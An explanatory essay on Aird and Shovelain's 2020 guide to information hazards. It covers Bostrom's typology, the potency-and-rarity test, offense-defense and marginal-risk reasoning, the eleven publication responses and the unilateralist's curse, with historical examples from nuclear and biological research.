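# Convergence Analysis's guide to information hazards and how researchers should handle them

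## What an information hazard is and why the authors say researchers should care

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such risks into many types, with examples ranging from bomb blueprints to spoiled football matches. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain's *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do* (2020) is a short, practical guide for people whose work might turn up dangerous information. They argue for taking the danger seriously, give a quick test for when to stop and think, and list eleven possible responses. The test considers how powerful the information is and how few others have it or soon will.

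Aird and Shovelain wrote the guide for Convergence Analysis and published it on 23 February 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose readers care about clear reasoning and risks from AI. The guide grew out of an earlier draft by Shovelain and the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson. Convergence Analysis began as a collaboration between Shovelain and David Kristoffersson, who worked from 2017 to 2021 on strategy for reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential. The group relaunched in March 2024 as an institute for AI scenarios and governance, according to LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page.

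The guide is the third of five posts in Convergence Analysis' *Information hazards and downside risks*, a series on unintended harm. Aird opened the series with a companion post, *What are information hazards?*, which explains Bostrom's concept and leaves the advice for later. The companion appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, on 5 February, and on LessWrong two weeks later. The guide seems to have appeared only on LessWrong. Aird commented under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the companion that the guide was out "over on LessWrong" and that most of the series would go there too. In June 2026, the forum's *Information hazard* topic list included the companion but not the guide.

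### Bostrom's definition and typology

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information, which could either do damage directly or help someone else to do it. He leaves out falsehoods, partly because the ways they do harm are mostly obvious, though a false report that a carcinogenic drug is safe can kill people. He also leaves out commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, which do harm but not mainly by informing anyone. When the harm is justified, as when the police learn a criminal's whereabouts, he sees a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

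Bostrom classifies information hazards by how the information travels and by the kind of harm that follows. He lists six modes of transfer. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once somebody has exploded a nuclear bomb, everyone else knows it can be done and attempts to copy it are more likely to succeed.

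Attention hazards are less intuitive because the information involved isn't secret. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has countless possible methods and no easy way to tell which would work best. If defenders spend most of their time discussing viral attacks, they tell an attacker that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The better the defenders are at finding their own worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker. So information that is already public isn't necessarily safe to repeat. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

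The other three modes come up less often in discussions of dangerous research. Template hazards arise when people imitate a bad model, such as a delinquent friend. Signaling hazards come from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots for fear of being taken for crackpots themselves. Evocation hazards come from how something is presented, as when a vivid account stirs up a state of mind that a dry one would not.

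Bostrom's list by effect is longer and more varied. He begins with adversarial risks, such as an enemy learning one's tactics or a rival job applicant knowing more. He then covers risks to social organisation and markets. In the used-car trade, for instance, only sellers know which cars are bad, so buyers offer low prices to protect themselves and owners of good cars stop selling. He illustrates risks from irrationality and error with an experiment in which people who saw a larger number come up on a wheel of fortune tended to guess that Africa had more countries. Risks to valuable states and activities include spoiled endings. Bostrom's father would avoid the news until he could watch a recorded football match, but his grandfather would give the result away. A separate group covers information technology, including systems that fail and government databases that work as designed but are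 later used by a tyrant.

The last group, development hazards, matters most for the guide. These arise when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that do damage, regardless of who is competing with whom. Bostrom's main example is physics. Many physicists had entered the profession for the joy of discovery and then found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombs relied partly on basic research in quantum and particle physics that nobody had undertaken as weapons work. Bostrom calls the physicists' lack of scruple "perhaps excusable" for its time but thinks the same negligence would be culpable now. In 2011 he already saw biology heading the same way, with DNA synthesis improving and the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens in the public domain.

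The two lists are meant to overlap. A pathogen's genome is a data hazard by mode of transfer. It is also an enemy hazard by effect if the worry is one hostile state, and a development hazard if the worry is accidents or misuse by many kinds of people.

### What the term does not mean

The term covers both a weapon design and a football score, so it is easy to use loosely, and Aird wrote the companion post partly to correct two misreadings. One is that an information hazard is a certain harm. It is only a risk, so it can exist even if nobody is ever hurt. Aird's example is a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, which creates a hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. In the comments he compares this with how we talk about the risk of dying in a car crash, which makes sense even for people who will never die in one. The concept is useful before publication, when the author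 has to decide whether to publish without knowing the outcome.

Aird wants people to have some specific reason for calling something an information hazard. When they have none and only think a possible risk is worth keeping in mind, he prefers "potential information hazard". He thinks it is unhelpful to call all biological research an information hazard.

The other misreading is that the term covers only information that hurts the person who knows it. Spoilers do this, but a weapon blueprint mostly endangers people who will never see it, and Convergence Analysis' companion post treats cases like the blueprint as the most worrying. Aird suggests calling the narrower class "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards". In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, defended the narrow usage in a post titled "Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info".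 Yudkowsky's post has 89 points on LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page and the companion post has 41, so Aird's correction has not settled the matter among the people he was addressing.

A subtler mistake is to call the information itself dangerous. Aird replaced a sentence that did this in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki with Bostrom's definition. He explained in the edit history of the *Information hazard* entry that the wording is misleading in cases like attention hazards, where the facts are already public and the added risk comes from someone drawing attention to them.

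In the companion's comments, Aird adds that information can be hazardous even if the world is better off with it, a point he doesn't think Bostrom made explicitly. A hazard is a risk of harm, and the harm may never happen or the benefits may be larger, so a researcher who has correctly identified an information hazard still has to work out whether to publish.

### The argument for caring

Aird and Shovelain start with Bostrom's examples of how much damage true information can do, then give two reasons the damage can be so large. The worst risks come from advanced technologies, which depend on information. Information is also much easier to share than to take back, since a scientist who regrets publishing a method can't make its readers forget it. Aird and Shovelain conclude that in some situations, developing or sharing a piece of information could do more expected harm than all the expected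 good the person does in the rest of their life.

"Expected" means weighted by probability. Suppose a disclosure has probability *p* of leading to a harm of size *H*, and everything else the person does is worth *G*. Aird and Shovelain claim that *pH* can exceed *G* even when *p* is tiny, because *H* can be so big. To use invented numbers, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ten million deaths comes to 100 expected deaths, more than most people will prevent in a career. They believe such cases will be much less common than hazards that are "simply very large" but don't outweigh a life's work. In both cases, they argue, some people could do as much good by avoiding a harmful disclosure as by the more usual ways of helping.

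Convergence Analysis expects only a small proportion of people ever to develop information that poses a catastrophic or existential risk. Its rough rule is that the topic deserves time from people who research, or often think about, advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. It says they have "non-negligible odds" of at some point "developing or learning of" something that poses substantial risks. This includes people who discover nothing themselves. A blogger who hears about a dangerous result can spread it as widely as the scientist who found it, and can create an attention hazard by highlighting information that was already public.

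A comment under the guide adds a point from a 2017 podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Someone who thinks their idea has a 1% chance of threatening human extinction will feel that it is almost certainly fine. Even if each such estimate is well calibrated, it is a terrible policy for everyone with such an idea to dismiss the risk. If a hundred people do so, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the ideas is a real threat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

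All this shows that true information can cause grave harm, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. Aird and Shovelain don't put a number on "non-negligible", and their examples come from Bostrom, who collected them to map the kinds of harm and declined to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

Bostrom also calls for less action than a reader of the guide might expect. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response". He thinks the benefits of information may be so large that, even after counting every hazard, people still invest too little in gathering and spreading it. He adds that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so. At the end of the paper he sketches two opposed policies. Universities could drop their unconditional devotion to truth and ask which fields deserve promotion, or they could stay loyal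 to free inquiry and accept any harm that results. He doesn't choose between them, but he remarks that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, because norms of honest reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions could wear them away.

The premise about technology has a different weakness. It covers nearly all research, since most science eventually feeds some technology. Bostrom counts even medical and agricultural advances that cut infant mortality as development hazards, because of the possible effects of overpopulation. If the link from information to technology were reason enough to hesitate, hardly anyone could publish. The lifetime comparison is awkward for researchers too, since much of the good they do also comes from publishing. Holding back ten harmless papers out of worry is a loss that belongs in the same comparison.

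Aird and Shovelain seem aware of this. They call constant worry about information hazards "paralyzing and unnecessary", and they ask only that people in a few fields learn about the topic and run a quick check. The argument seems strong enough to justify such a small request, since the check takes a few minutes and researchers who know where nuclear physics led can't easily claim that they never thought of such risks. They don't use it to argue for a general presumption against publishing, which it would be much too weak to support.

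### Reception

The guide drew little notice on LessWrong. By August 2026 it had four comments and 18 points, the forum's measure of reader votes, according to LessWrong's topic list. Its score was the lowest of the five posts in its series. Davis Kingsley's much shorter 2018 post, "Terrorism, Tylenol, and dangerous information", had 158 points.

The guide's most favourable reception came from Nonlinear, a new incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future. Nonlinear wanted to understand information hazards before it launched anything, so a summer intern, Corey Wood, went through the literature. Wood's notes, first intended for internal use, became Nonlinear's *We summarized the top info hazard articles* (2021). They cover the guide's test and nine of its eleven responses. The guide was one of only two items on the accompanying reading list to receive the top priority score of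 10. The other was a paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. Nonlinear's endorsement is strong, but it reflects one small organisation's reading.

A 2023 review of technologies that could increase the risks from nuclear weapons links to the companion post, as do several of Aird's later pieces. The further reading in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry includes Aird's collection of sources on information hazards but not the guide.

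## The test: how powerful and how rare is the information?

Convergence Analysis designed the test for one person who is about to develop or share information. An organisation could use many of the same ideas with some changes. A researcher can also run the test before starting a project by considering what the work is likely to reveal, although the answers will be rougher.

The researcher first checks whether the information has anything to do with advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. If it doesn't, Aird and Shovelain advise not worrying about it. If it does, the researcher considers its potency, meaning how large an effect it could have, which depends on how many people it may affect, how strongly, and for how long. What someone had for breakfast has almost no potency, while the fact that nuclear weapons are possible has a great deal. If potency is low, the researcher can go ahead.

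If potency is high, the next consideration is counterfactual rarity, meaning how few other people already have the information, or something like it, or will soon get it anyway. This depends on how much specialised knowledge it takes to reach the information, how counterintuitive it is, and what incentives people have to develop and share it. The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is potent but not at all rare. Aird and Shovelain give a new way to engineer a virus as an example of information that could be both potent and rare.

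For potent information that is already common knowledge, Convergence Analysis recommends considering implementation-related responses, which reduce the risk without affecting the information's development or spread. For instance, governments can control access to nuclear materials or try to establish norms against building nuclear weapons. Hiding the fact that these weapons are possible would achieve little now, because the main obstacle is building them. For information that is both potent and rare, researchers should further assess how hazardous it is and consider information-related responses, which prevent or shape its development or spread. Someone who suspects that a project would reveal a new way to engineer a virus might drop it, or push for review of such research before it starts.

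Aird and Shovelain give no cut-off for "high" at either step, so two careful people could get different answers. The opening filter is also imprecise. One of their later examples is a biology student who finds a weakness in the health system that terrorists could exploit. The weakness isn't obviously an advanced technology and may not be a catastrophic risk, so a student who took the filter literally could stop there.

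Potency measures the size of an effect, whether good or bad, so the same procedure works for beneficial information. The number of marbles in a jar has too little effect to be worth considering further. The value of handwashing is highly potent information but widely known, so in many communities providing clean water will do more good than repeating the message. A cure for cancer would be potent and rare, so it is worth researching or, if someone has just found one, telling more doctors about.

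The guide's closing summary doesn't quite match this procedure. In the summary, Aird and Shovelain write that readers needn't worry if the answer to "both questions" is no, meaning that the information is neither potent nor rare. In the flowchart, low potency is enough on its own. The flowchart is better because it covers trivial private facts. Hardly anyone else knows what a given person had for breakfast, so that information is rare, and the summary leaves its status unclear.

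### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows what rarity does. The expected harm that publishing adds is the size of the harm multiplied by the rise in its probability:

added expected harm = *H* × (*p* if published − *p* if not)

Suppose a researcher finds a method that could help someone cause an outbreak killing a million people. The numbers here are invented. The probability of such an outbreak is 11 in 10,000 if the researcher publishes the method, but varies from case to case if the researcher stays silent.

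| Who else has the method | Probability if the researcher is silent | Probability if they publish | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Several groups will within a year | 10 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Everyone in the field | 10.99 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 1 |

After publication, the world faces 1,100 expected deaths in every row. Rarity determines only how many of them the researcher could prevent by keeping quiet. In the last row, keeping quiet prevents one death, and preventing the other 1,099 depends on vaccines and laboratory controls. This is the reasoning behind implementation-related responses.

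The test leaves the benefits of publishing to a later step, where going ahead as normal is one of the eleven responses. Suppose the method also makes a gene therapy possible, and publishing it when nobody else has it would save 300 lives. In the first row, publishing still causes a net loss of 700 lives. In the second row, publishing leads to 100 deaths, so it would do more good than harm if it still saved 300 lives. But if several groups will have the method within a year, patients will probably get most of the therapy's benefit anyway. If publishing now saves only 30 extra lives, it causes a net loss of 70.

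So when information is less rare, sharing it tends to do both less good and less harm. Rarity shows how much is at stake in one person's decision, but it changes which choice is better only when the people who would misuse the information and the people who would benefit differ in what they would otherwise have known. It's therefore a poor way to decide whether to publish, but a reasonable way to decide whether a problem deserves an afternoon's thought, which is all Aird and Shovelain use it for.

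### Public information can still do harm

The flowchart handles attention hazards badly because their harm comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. In Aird and Shovelain's own example, someone reads about a technology in academic journals and warns national security policymakers, who would never have read those journals, how dangerous it is. The warning makes it more likely that someone will weaponize the technology. Yet anyone who ran the test beforehand could reasonably have concluded that the information wasn't rare, since it was already in the literature.

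*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how, when Western powers publicly repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that they thought the weapons useful. Japan went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. Neither Japan nor Al-Qaeda needed to learn a secret method. Bostrom adds that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is a clue to how promising it is.

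Search tools create a more everyday version of the problem. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a paper on the ethics of studying material exposed on the preprint site arXiv, distinguishes information buried among millions of files from information a study has made easy to find. It recommends reporting totals and avoiding unnecessary identifiers.

The best reply is in a footnote to the guide, where Aird and Shovelain suggest an alternative or additional check, comparing the information with the known types of hazard to look for ways it could do harm. For example, someone who remembers attention hazards might wonder whether an article could bring something to the wrong people's notice. A researcher can also consider how rare the message is, as well as the technology. People who might act on the information may already know that a technology exists but not that it would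 make a good weapon. Either check works, but neither is in the flowchart, which is what hurried readers will use.

Recognizing an attention hazard doesn't settle whether to publish. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that language models can help people with little bioscience training perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. Its impact statement describes the paper as a potential attention hazard because would-be attackers can learn from it that a barrier has fallen. The researchers left out operational detail but published the findings because they thought concealing them would hold back governance and access controls.

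### Rare among whom?

Aird and Shovelain define rarity by how many people have the information or soon will, but they don't specify which people. A technique that every virologist could work out in an afternoon, for example, is common among virologists but may be unknown to everyone who wants to start an epidemic.

Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because those attackers probably know the facts already or will soon find them. But publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have made it themselves. Attackers' resources also matter, since the same biological information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a terrorist who lacks the means to use it.

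The guide contains the beginnings of an answer. In arguing that people should care about the topic, Aird and Shovelain remark that many malicious people may not be especially intelligent or creative, so it may be unexpectedly easy to come up with something they haven't thought of. The test doesn't include this point, but it could without any new steps. The researcher would ask how many of the people able and willing to misuse the information don't have it yet. This is harder to answer than whether colleagues know it, because researchers rarely know the people who might misuse it.

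Potency needs similar care because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, many biological risks require several pieces of information. A single piece is less hazardous the more of the others are missing. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous, and it may be a practical laboratory skill rather than a result. The danger can also grow after publication, for example if a technique an attacker would need is about to become much cheaper. When the hazard is unclear, they usually favour caution, since underestimating it is worse than overestimating it.

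### When someone else will publish anyway

The most fundamental objection comes from Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which Aird and Shovelain read only after writing their guide. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because the paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore both arguments and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

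The invented outbreak illustrates their concern if only ten laboratories have the method. Expected deaths are 100 if all ten stay silent and 1,100 if any of them publishes. Each laboratory assumes that the other nine will publish, correctly calculates that its own paper adds almost nothing, and publishes. Together, the ten add 1,000 expected deaths.

A defender of the guide can answer that no single researcher sets the rule for a field. If the other nine will publish regardless, the tenth protects nobody by staying silent and gives up whatever good the paper would have done. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Shevlane and Dafoe exclude only publication by other researchers. They still count the chance that attackers will discover the information themselves or get it from each other.

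AI companies now face the same choice on a larger scale. They often judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk as minimal if an openly downloadable model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might relax its precautions because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

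For misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that this leaves total risk unchanged only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold and the other two questionable. Even if every company judged its own contribution correctly, small increases could accumulate unnoticed, and the least careful company could set the standard for everyone.

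Some people still defend the marginal calculation. A commenter under *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post attacking the practice, imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI. Whichever builds it first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe, in which case everyone dies. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points to an already high risk. The commenter accepted that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination, which is what Shevlane and Dafoe care about.

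Companies can ask both questions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's risk reports now assess overall as well as marginal risk. Which question an individual researcher should ask probably depends on who else has the finding. If only a few groups have it and the researcher could phone them, the field-wide question is practical and the researcher should ask it. If hundreds of strangers have it, the guide's question is closer to the choice the researcher actually faces.

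### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe offer the main alternative to the guide's test, weighing how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

On the attackers' side, they first consider counterfactual possession, which is close to the guide's rarity but concerns would-be attackers specifically. They then consider whether attackers would read and understand the research, and whether it contains everything attackers need or they would also have to invest heavily in equipment and expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help attackers too, as when the design of a detection system shows how to evade it.

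Together these factors mean that attackers in a middle band of capability gain most, since the least capable can't use the knowledge and the most capable would have found it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this band the "Goldilocks zone". Its position depends on the type of information. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If a piece of software lets a novice break into computers, the band extends down to novices. One AI publication can have several bands, because the scientific insight helps strong researchers who had just missed it, the code helps weaker ones, and the trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train their own.

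The guide's test has no step for defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already know about the problem, whether they could use the information, and how many more people would work on a solution once it was public. They also ask whether an effective defence exists and what it would cost to put in place everywhere. The answers often favour publishing software flaws, since a programmer can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. The case for publishing is much weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

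Adding defenders to the worked example can reverse its result. Suppose publication would let vaccine makers, who wouldn't otherwise learn of the method, halve the deaths from any outbreak. Expected deaths after publication then fall from 1,100 to 550. If attackers were unlikely to find the method themselves, silence would have meant 100 expected deaths, so publishing still adds 450. If they were about to find it, silence would have meant 1,000, so publishing prevents 450. A single score for rarity hides the useful comparison, which is between what attackers lack and what defenders lack.

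Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that are hard to change. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, for example, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)* draws a more favourable lesson from computer security: an active research community with access to AI systems can make them more robust, and shutting researchers out won't make them go away. That is a good argument for letting outsiders test systems, but it doesn't show that every weakness they find has a defence.

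The framework deliberately leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so it wouldn't count the gene therapy in the worked example. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore call their analysis one input to a decision about publishing, and accept that a paper may be worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders. They concentrate on deliberate misuse, although an appendix suggests that similar questions apply to careless users. The guide's definition of potency already includes accidents. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions take much longer to answer than Aird and Shovelain's quick test, so they make most sense for the few findings that the test marks as potent, including those that would fail it as common knowledge.

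## The eleven responses and the problem of choosing among them

A researcher whose finding looks both potent and rare still has to decide what to do about it. Aird and Shovelain offer eleven options. They order the first nine very roughly from mildest, for when the expected harm is fairly low, to most extreme. They list the last two separately because either could count as information-related or implementation-related.

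| | Response | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop or share the information | Nothing |
| 2 | Develop it but don't share it yet | Timing |
| 3 | Think more about the risks | Timing |
| 4 | Frame it to reduce the risks | Content |
| 5 | Develop or share only part of it | Content |
| 6 | Share it with only some people | Audience |
| 7 | Avoid developing or sharing it | Whether it comes out at all |
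| 8 | Monitor whether others may develop or share it | Other people's conduct |
| 9 | Make others less likely to develop or share it | Other people's conduct |
| 10 | Develop countermeasures | How much harm it can do |
| 11 | Improve the groups that might discover or use it | Other people's conduct |

### What the responses involve

The guide's examples include an AI safety researcher and a biology student who has found a weakness in the health system that terrorists could exploit. Suppose the researcher has an idea for making AI systems safer that might also make them more powerful.

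The first response is to publish, after thinking the idea over and deciding that it would barely help anyone build a stronger system. If that is less clear, the researcher can finish the work and decide about publication later, or think harder about the risks, either before continuing or while working. Delaying publication protects less than it seems to if the notes could leak, which is one reason Lewis and colleagues want scientists to anticipate hazards before they do the work. The student has already made the discovery and can only decide what to do with it.

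Reframing means explaining the information in a way that changes who it reaches or how they use it. The student could write about how hospitals should protect themselves and leave out how an attack would work. Sharing only part of the information goes further, but Aird and Shovelain warn that readers could reconstruct the rest. A detailed description of the repair, for example, could reveal the flaw. Leaving information out can also cause harm because, as Bostrom points out, some hazards come from partial information and are remedied by providing more.

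The student could instead tell only the health officials who can fix the problem. Aird and Shovelain give two reasons for sharing with a chosen few: to get their opinion on the danger, and to let them prepare defences. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in *Bioinfohazards*, a guide to sharing risky biological information, note that telling one key researcher can sometimes achieve almost all the benefit of telling everyone. Telling no one would be worse, because the weakness would remain.

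The next two responses are aimed at other people. In the first, someone who monitors a field and finds others approaching the same discovery can warn them, alert the authorities, or make the information harder to act on. The second is to make discovery less likely, which might mean deleting one's own notes or steering people away from the books and concepts that led to the idea. A commenter under the guide wanted to promote ideas that make the dangerous one look ridiculous, which is more openly deceptive than anything on the guide's list. The commenter's example, probably fictional, was a government encouraging flying-saucer stories to hide its advanced aircraft.

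Countermeasures prevent or repair the harm. Building them may mean developing the hazardous information further, since the student can't design a good repair without understanding the flaw. The last response is to improve the values or abilities of the people who might find or use the information. Making them more altruistic probably reduces the risk, but making them more capable does so only if they already have good intentions and handle secrets well.

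### Choosing without a rule

Aird and Shovelain say they don't offer specific guidance on which response suits which situation, but hope to in later work. Their ordering suggests matching the severity of the response to the expected harm. That isn't enough to decide the student's case, where the best plan probably combines several responses, such as telling the officials, helping with the repair, and perhaps publishing once the repair is in place. Guidance was scarce elsewhere too. Conjecture, an AI safety company, later remarked that very few forum posts on the subject had tried to turn the discussion into a policy anyone could follow.

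The guide notes that people can often switch responses later, especially if they start with a cautious one, which is a reason to start cautiously. A finding that three people know can be shared with three thousand next month, but once three thousand know it, it can't be made secret again. The danger may also grow after release. According to Crawford and colleagues, the smallpox genome wasn't particularly dangerous when scientists put it online, because nobody could yet build an organism from its sequence. DNA synthesis later became cheap, and by then nobody could withdraw the genome.

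Starting cautiously can also do harm. During an epidemic, more people die if researchers wait a month to share a treatment. Silence can close off options too, since a warning about an insecure design does the most good before everyone has adopted the design. The case for waiting is strongest when the benefits of sharing will still be available later and the harm would be irreversible.

Andrew Critch describes how to share a potentially dangerous idea gradually in the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), an interview that a commenter quoted under the guide. He says a person with such an idea should find three close, trusted people who reason well about extinction risk and ask them to consider the consequences and whom to tell next, rather than blog about it right away. The group then grows slowly, as when a software company gives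 a new feature to a few users before releasing it to everyone, until the idea proves harmless or the group understands the danger and has a plan.

Critch's reason is that individual worry is too weak a trigger. He compares this to five friends who arrive at a potluck with no food because each expected someone else to bring it. The 63% risk from a hundred people with such ideas depends on the chances being independent. If all hundred had the same idea, and it was either deadly or harmless for everyone, the risk would be 1%. The advice would still hold, because a few days of checking would be a small burden compared with a 1% chance of extinction.

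Critch doesn't explain how the group can tell that an idea is harmless, and he admits he doesn't know what the eventual plan will be. Three close friends may also share the blind spot that made the idea look safe.

Another commenter suggested that groups borrow from military practice, which has separate systems for two kinds of secret. Operations security protects plans that lose most of their value to an adversary once a specific activity is over. Classification protects information that stays harmful afterwards, using detailed rules for marking and handling it. The commenter thought the full system too burdensome for research groups smaller than the Manhattan Project, but suggested that they could still appoint one person to decide how sensitive each document is. The distinction also helps individuals, since delay is enough for a secret that expires in six months but a lasting one may need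 a stronger response.

### The unilateralist's curse

Careful individual judgement can also fail because one person can release information that most others would withhold, even when they all want the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a team of HIV vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne strain. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

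When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If each of *N* people independently has probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful finding safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is true even if nobody is reckless or biased. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

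Bostrom and colleagues give an example from 1979. Only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake, but the magazine's decision alone was enough to override the decisions of four governments.

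This matters a great deal for a guide written for individuals, because five researchers could each follow Aird and Shovelain's advice conscientiously and, as a group, still produce a bad result two times in five. The rarity test can make things worse. A researcher who learns that four other groups already have a finding may conclude that it isn't rare and publish it. But if those groups considered publishing and decided against it, their silence is evidence that publication is a bad idea. The researcher needs to find out whether the others judged the finding dangerous or are still writing it up.

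Consultation doesn't automatically help either. Someone who follows Critch's advice and tells three people raises the number of people who could publish from one to four. If each acts on their own judgement, with the same 10% chance of error, the risk of a mistaken release rises from 10% to about 34%. So the group should agree on how it will decide before anyone hears the details.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the unilateralist's curse. The first is for people to share their evidence and reasoning, although this may itself spread the hazard and may not produce agreement. The second is for each person to discount their own optimism by asking what the finding is probably worth if everyone else in their position would keep quiet. In one version of the model, where the typical error in judging a project's value is 1 unit, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate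 above zero. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Discounting needs no communication, so it works even for a secret that nobody can safely discuss, but few people can put numbers on such a judgement.

The third way is to go along with the group while still disagreeing. People might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't talk, imagine how a vote would go. Voting helps, for example, when five people each misjudge a finding 10% of the time, in either direction.

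| Who decides | Chance of releasing a harmful finding | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The middle row is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and it is easy to create by accident. Davis (2020) points out in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* that a panel of pre-readers has this problem if any one of them can stop a post. So does a researcher who shows a draft to five cautious colleagues and drops it at the first objection. A commenter on Davis's post suggested the obvious remedy of having the pre-readers vote.

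### When deferring to the group goes wrong

The vote does so well in the table because the five people make their mistakes independently. If they all trust the same expert, they will be wrong together, and the chance of releasing a harmful finding goes back to 10%. A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, therefore recommends thinking independently but acting with others. Bostrom and colleagues also note that giving a vote only to those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea, as well as everyone else the project will affect.

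A more basic worry is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that where a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle would make the bias worse.

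*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession further, arguing that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissent already discourage independent action almost everywhere, so people who want someone to hold back should point to specific harms. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a middle position. A chemist who spots a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such safeguards: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies.

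That is close to what the guide covers, so its readers should probably take the curse more seriously than most people need to. Deference still fails when the group has an interest in silence, as officials may when a document embarrasses them. It also depends on everyone complying. In 1997, a rabbit virus began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused permission to release it as pest control. Crawford and colleagues report that the authorities believe farmers smuggled it in.

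### The costs of secrecy and suppression

Trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Asking strangers to stop discussing something is much more likely to have this effect than deleting one's own notes.

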